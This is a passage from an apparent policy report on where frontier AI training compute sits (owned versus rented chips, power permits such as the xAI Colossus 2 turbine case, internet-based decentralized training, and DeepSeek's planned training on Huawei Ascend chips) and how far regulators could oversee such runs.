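Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the best available figures for what the five largest American developers used:

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90 percent range | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Parent company |
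| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Parent company |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 615,000 | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Own chips |

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million of the 6.1 million H100-equivalents, so developers rented about 48 percent of this compute and got the other 52 percent from their own or their parent companies' chips. Meta may also have rented about 91,000 H100-equivalents, which would raise the rented share to 49 percent. If the errors in every estimate shifted the rented share in the same direction, it could be as low as 30 percent or as high as 64 percent.

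So a control that worked only through independent cloud providers would have missed about half of frontier compute at the end of 2025. The share of large training runs it missed might have been higher or lower, because these figures also include experiments and running finished models. OpenAI, for example, used about half its compute in 2025 to serve users. Nobody outside the companies has a comparable breakdown for training alone.

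The rented share has probably grown since. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before, and Anthropic has taken over capacity that SpaceX built for itself. Even Meta has signed contracts with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius that could total $7 billion or $8 billion a year. But Meta also plans to finish Hyperion, a site of about 1,632 megawatts, in 2028, which would reduce the rented share.

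### Chip sales, power and duties on the owner

A company that trains on its own machines still has to buy chips. Nvidia knows roughly how many it has sold to SpaceX, but export controls do not apply to sales within the United States, and no federal law requires Nvidia to report them. Google does not need Nvidia for most of its chips. A government that wanted a record of domestic purchases would have to require chip makers to provide it. The record would show which buyers had enough chips to train a large model, but not whether they had trained one.

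Power has been the more awkward dependency for SpaceX. To start Colossus 2 quickly, xAI put gas turbines on trailers across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. The state regulator told xAI that it needed no air permits because the turbines were "temporary" and "mobile", according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April 2026. In its complaint, it counted at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of 495 megawatts, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). The computers at Colossus 2 could then draw about 490 megawatts, so losing the turbines would have stopped most of the cluster.

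The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the suit and called the data center "a matter of paramount national security". Judge Debra Brown refused. On October 30 she also rejected xAI's request and ruled that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules. She had not yet decided whether to stop the turbines while the case continued. SpaceX has told investors that an injunction or a revoked permit could harm its AI business, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*. It plans to replace the unpermitted turbines with a permitted power plant, but that is expected to take at least a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026).

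A permit is a poor tool for controlling a training run, though. The October ruling came more than six months after the NAACP sued, whereas the first 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about ten days. Because the Clean Air Act concerns air pollution, a judge can shut down a turbine for emitting nitrogen oxides but has no reason under the Act to ask what the electricity is for. And in this case the federal government wanted the site to keep running.

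Permits and power contracts are better as early warning, because a developer has to find land, turbines and cooling equipment long before it can train anything. Some buyers now wait more than five years for a large gas turbine. The turbine supplier may also stay involved. *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* (SemiAnalysis, 2025) reported that a joint venture would own about 900 megawatts of xAI's turbines, with Solaris, an energy company, holding 50.1 percent and xAI the rest. Solaris can measure the electricity the turbines supply but knows little about the computing it powers.

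That leaves duties on the developer, such as those in California's SB 53, which apply whether a company rents its chips or owns them. What the developer reports is hard to check. A cloud provider can use chip-hours to rule out a very large run by a small customer such as Arcee. The same calculation can't rule one out at Colossus 2, where 90 days at full speed would allow about 86 runs of 10²⁶ operations. A regulator would do better to assume that the owner of such a cluster can cross any threshold, and to inspect the cluster or require outside audits.

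### Training over the internet

People can also train a model together on computers in many places, connected only by the internet. Slow connections are the main obstacle, because the computers normally have to exchange their changes to the model's parameters after every training step. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. At that speed, one exchange for a model with 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek's V3, would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

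The computers can avoid much of this by exchanging results less often. In a method called DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their changes. The resulting model is only slightly worse. Combining changes every 500 steps would cut the 5,000 years to about ten, and also sending each number in 4 bits instead of 32 would cut it to a little over one. A home computer could not hold a model of that size, so some groups split the model and give each participant a few of its layers.

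Less frequent exchange makes the trained model worse, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Going from one site to eight lowers quality about as much as cutting training compute by a third. Epoch AI extended that trend and estimated that a run with 10,000 sites would need six times the compute of an ordinary run to produce an equally good model.

The largest runs so far are tiny by the standards of the leading laboratories. Pluralis Research, a company that develops this kind of training, describes one in *Agora* (2026). In that run, 330 contributors, most using consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters in 40 days. About 19 H100s in a data center could have done the same arithmetic in that time.

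*Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a much larger run, with 72 billion parameters. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists 1.1 trillion training tokens and more than 20 contributors, each with at least eight B200s or the equivalent. That is data center equipment, so the run was closer to a group of small clusters than to a network of home computers. Clark (2026) judged in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with the model in 2023 or 2024.

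| Model | Where it was trained | FLOP | Share of Grok 4's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | Over the internet | 2.6 × 10²² | 0.005% |
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 6 × 10²² | 0.01% |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 0.1% |
| Trinity Large | Rented cluster | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 | Data center | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 100% |

The figure for Grok 4, an earlier xAI model, follows from Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. The figures in the first four rows come from the standard formula. Arcee's Trinity Large took nearly three times as much compute as the largest of the internet runs. If the compute used in frontier runs has kept growing fivefold a year since December 2025, it is now about 5,000 times what Covenant-72B used.

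### Whether internet training could catch up

Internet training has grown quickly from a very small base. Epoch AI found that the largest such runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold a year for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up with frontier training in about five and a half years.

The 2026 runs do not seem to have followed that trend. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the largest internet runs at up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, apparently including one still in progress. Twentyfold growth would mean a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026, and neither Covenant-72B nor Pluralis-8B came close. Two runs are not much evidence, and a single large project could bring growth back to the trend.

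The harder problem is probably finding enough chips. Epoch AI compared training networks with two earlier projects that pooled other people's computers. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that rate, it would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, and the same amount spent on AI chips could support a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

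The Bitcoin comparison seems too favorable. Bitcoin pays its participants automatically, while contributors to a jointly trained model would earn nothing until someone sold it or otherwise profited from it. Epoch AI itself thought that frontier-scale runs were technically feasible over the internet but that nobody was likely to gather the compute for one this decade. Prime Intellect, which organized INTELLECT-1, trained its larger INTELLECT-3 centrally.

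Reinforcement learning suits scattered computers better, because each one can generate attempts at a task for a long time without contacting the others. More than 800 machines helped train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, in this way. But the training started from a model that someone else had already pre-trained, so most of the total compute behind INTELLECT-2 did not come from these machines.

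Chip sales and power permits offer little control over a run like Pluralis-8B, since shops sell consumer graphics cards to anyone and no single site needs much electricity. The organizer is easier to find, because a company supplied the software and published the result for each of these runs, and a law could place duties on that company. Such a law might not fit every project. In Agora, no participant ever holds the complete model, so a law that defined the developer as whoever possesses the parameters would apply to nobody. For now, these gaps matter little for the largest models, since Covenant-72B used about half a percent of 10²⁶ operations. They matter more for small specialised models, which compute thresholds miss anyway.

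Large companies may also link several of their own data centers for a single run. Such a run would need huge buildings and dedicated fiber-optic cables, so it would be about as visible as Colossus 2.

### DeepSeek and Huawei

Most of China's AI compute is inside China, where neither the November rule nor an American cloud provider can cut off access to it. Much of it is Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought or smuggled, but Huawei's Ascend chips are becoming more important.

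DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027, according to *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes this to unnamed industry sources quoted by a Chinese newspaper. Later in November, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times cited people familiar with the matter who said DeepSeek had already been training V5 on Ascend chips. The reports may refer to different stages of the work. DeepSeek did not comment.

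If V5 succeeds, it will be the first major DeepSeek model pre-trained on Huawei chips. Until now, DeepSeek had mostly used them to run finished models. Huawei said its chips were used for some of the training of V4, which came out in April 2026, but did not say how much (The Straits Times, *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*). In June, a Huawei-led team reported that it had adjusted all 1.6 trillion parameters of a DeepSeek model in post-training, the stage that refines a model after pre-training, using about 1,000 older Ascend 910C chips (James (2026), *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). This shows that the software works on a model of that size, but pre-training usually needs far more chips running together for far longer.

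### Speed and supply of the Ascend 950

The Ascend 950 comes in two versions. The 950DT, meant partly for training, has 144 gigabytes of fast memory that Huawei developed itself, according to the Russian article *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026). The 950PR, meant mainly for processing users' prompts, performs 1,784 trillion 4-bit operations per second, less than a seventh as many as Nvidia's B300. If the 950PR is half as fast at 8 bits, as is common, it has a little less than half the 8-bit speed of an H100.

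Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its latest chips in 2026. If they all had the speed of the 950PR, a year's output would have the computing power of about 340,000 H100s, less than a third of Colossus 2's. This is a rough figure, because the training version may be faster. Huawei's main difficulty is manufacturing, because US export controls limit its access to the machines that make advanced chips. It plans two new chips for 2027, which will still be slower than Nvidia's best.

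Chinese developers are already short of compute. In mid-November DeepSeek began limiting the length of documents its chatbot would read, to free chips for training. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers shortly after it released Kimi K3. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said that a lack of compute had repeatedly slowed their research. DeepSeek's choice suggests that a developer short of chips will cut service to users before it gives up a training run.

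Huawei has installed many of its latest chips at a site in Horinger County, Inner Mongolia. The site has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, equal to about 78,000 H100s. At 40 percent of full speed, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. Huawei's chips may well run less efficiently on a new kind of job, and the site has other users to serve, but even at 20 percent of full speed the run would take less than three months. There are therefore already enough Chinese chips for a run above the American thresholds, though not for many such runs at once.

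The United States can still affect such runs by controlling the supply of chips and, above all, of the machines that make them. Congress is considering tighter controls on both. These controls limit China's total number of chips over years, but they cannot target a single dangerous run. They also depend on Japan and the Netherlands as long as some essential machines, such as ASML's, come only from foreign companies. Energy is unlikely to hold China back, since its access to energy is at least as good as that of the United States.

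Only the Chinese government could impose requirements on DeepSeek or inspect the site in Horinger. If DeepSeek does train V5 in a data center that Huawei operates, a separate company will be able to count the chip-hours and switch off the machines, as is the case when OpenAI trains at Abilene. But Huawei would report to Beijing, and anyone else who wanted its records would need an agreement with China.
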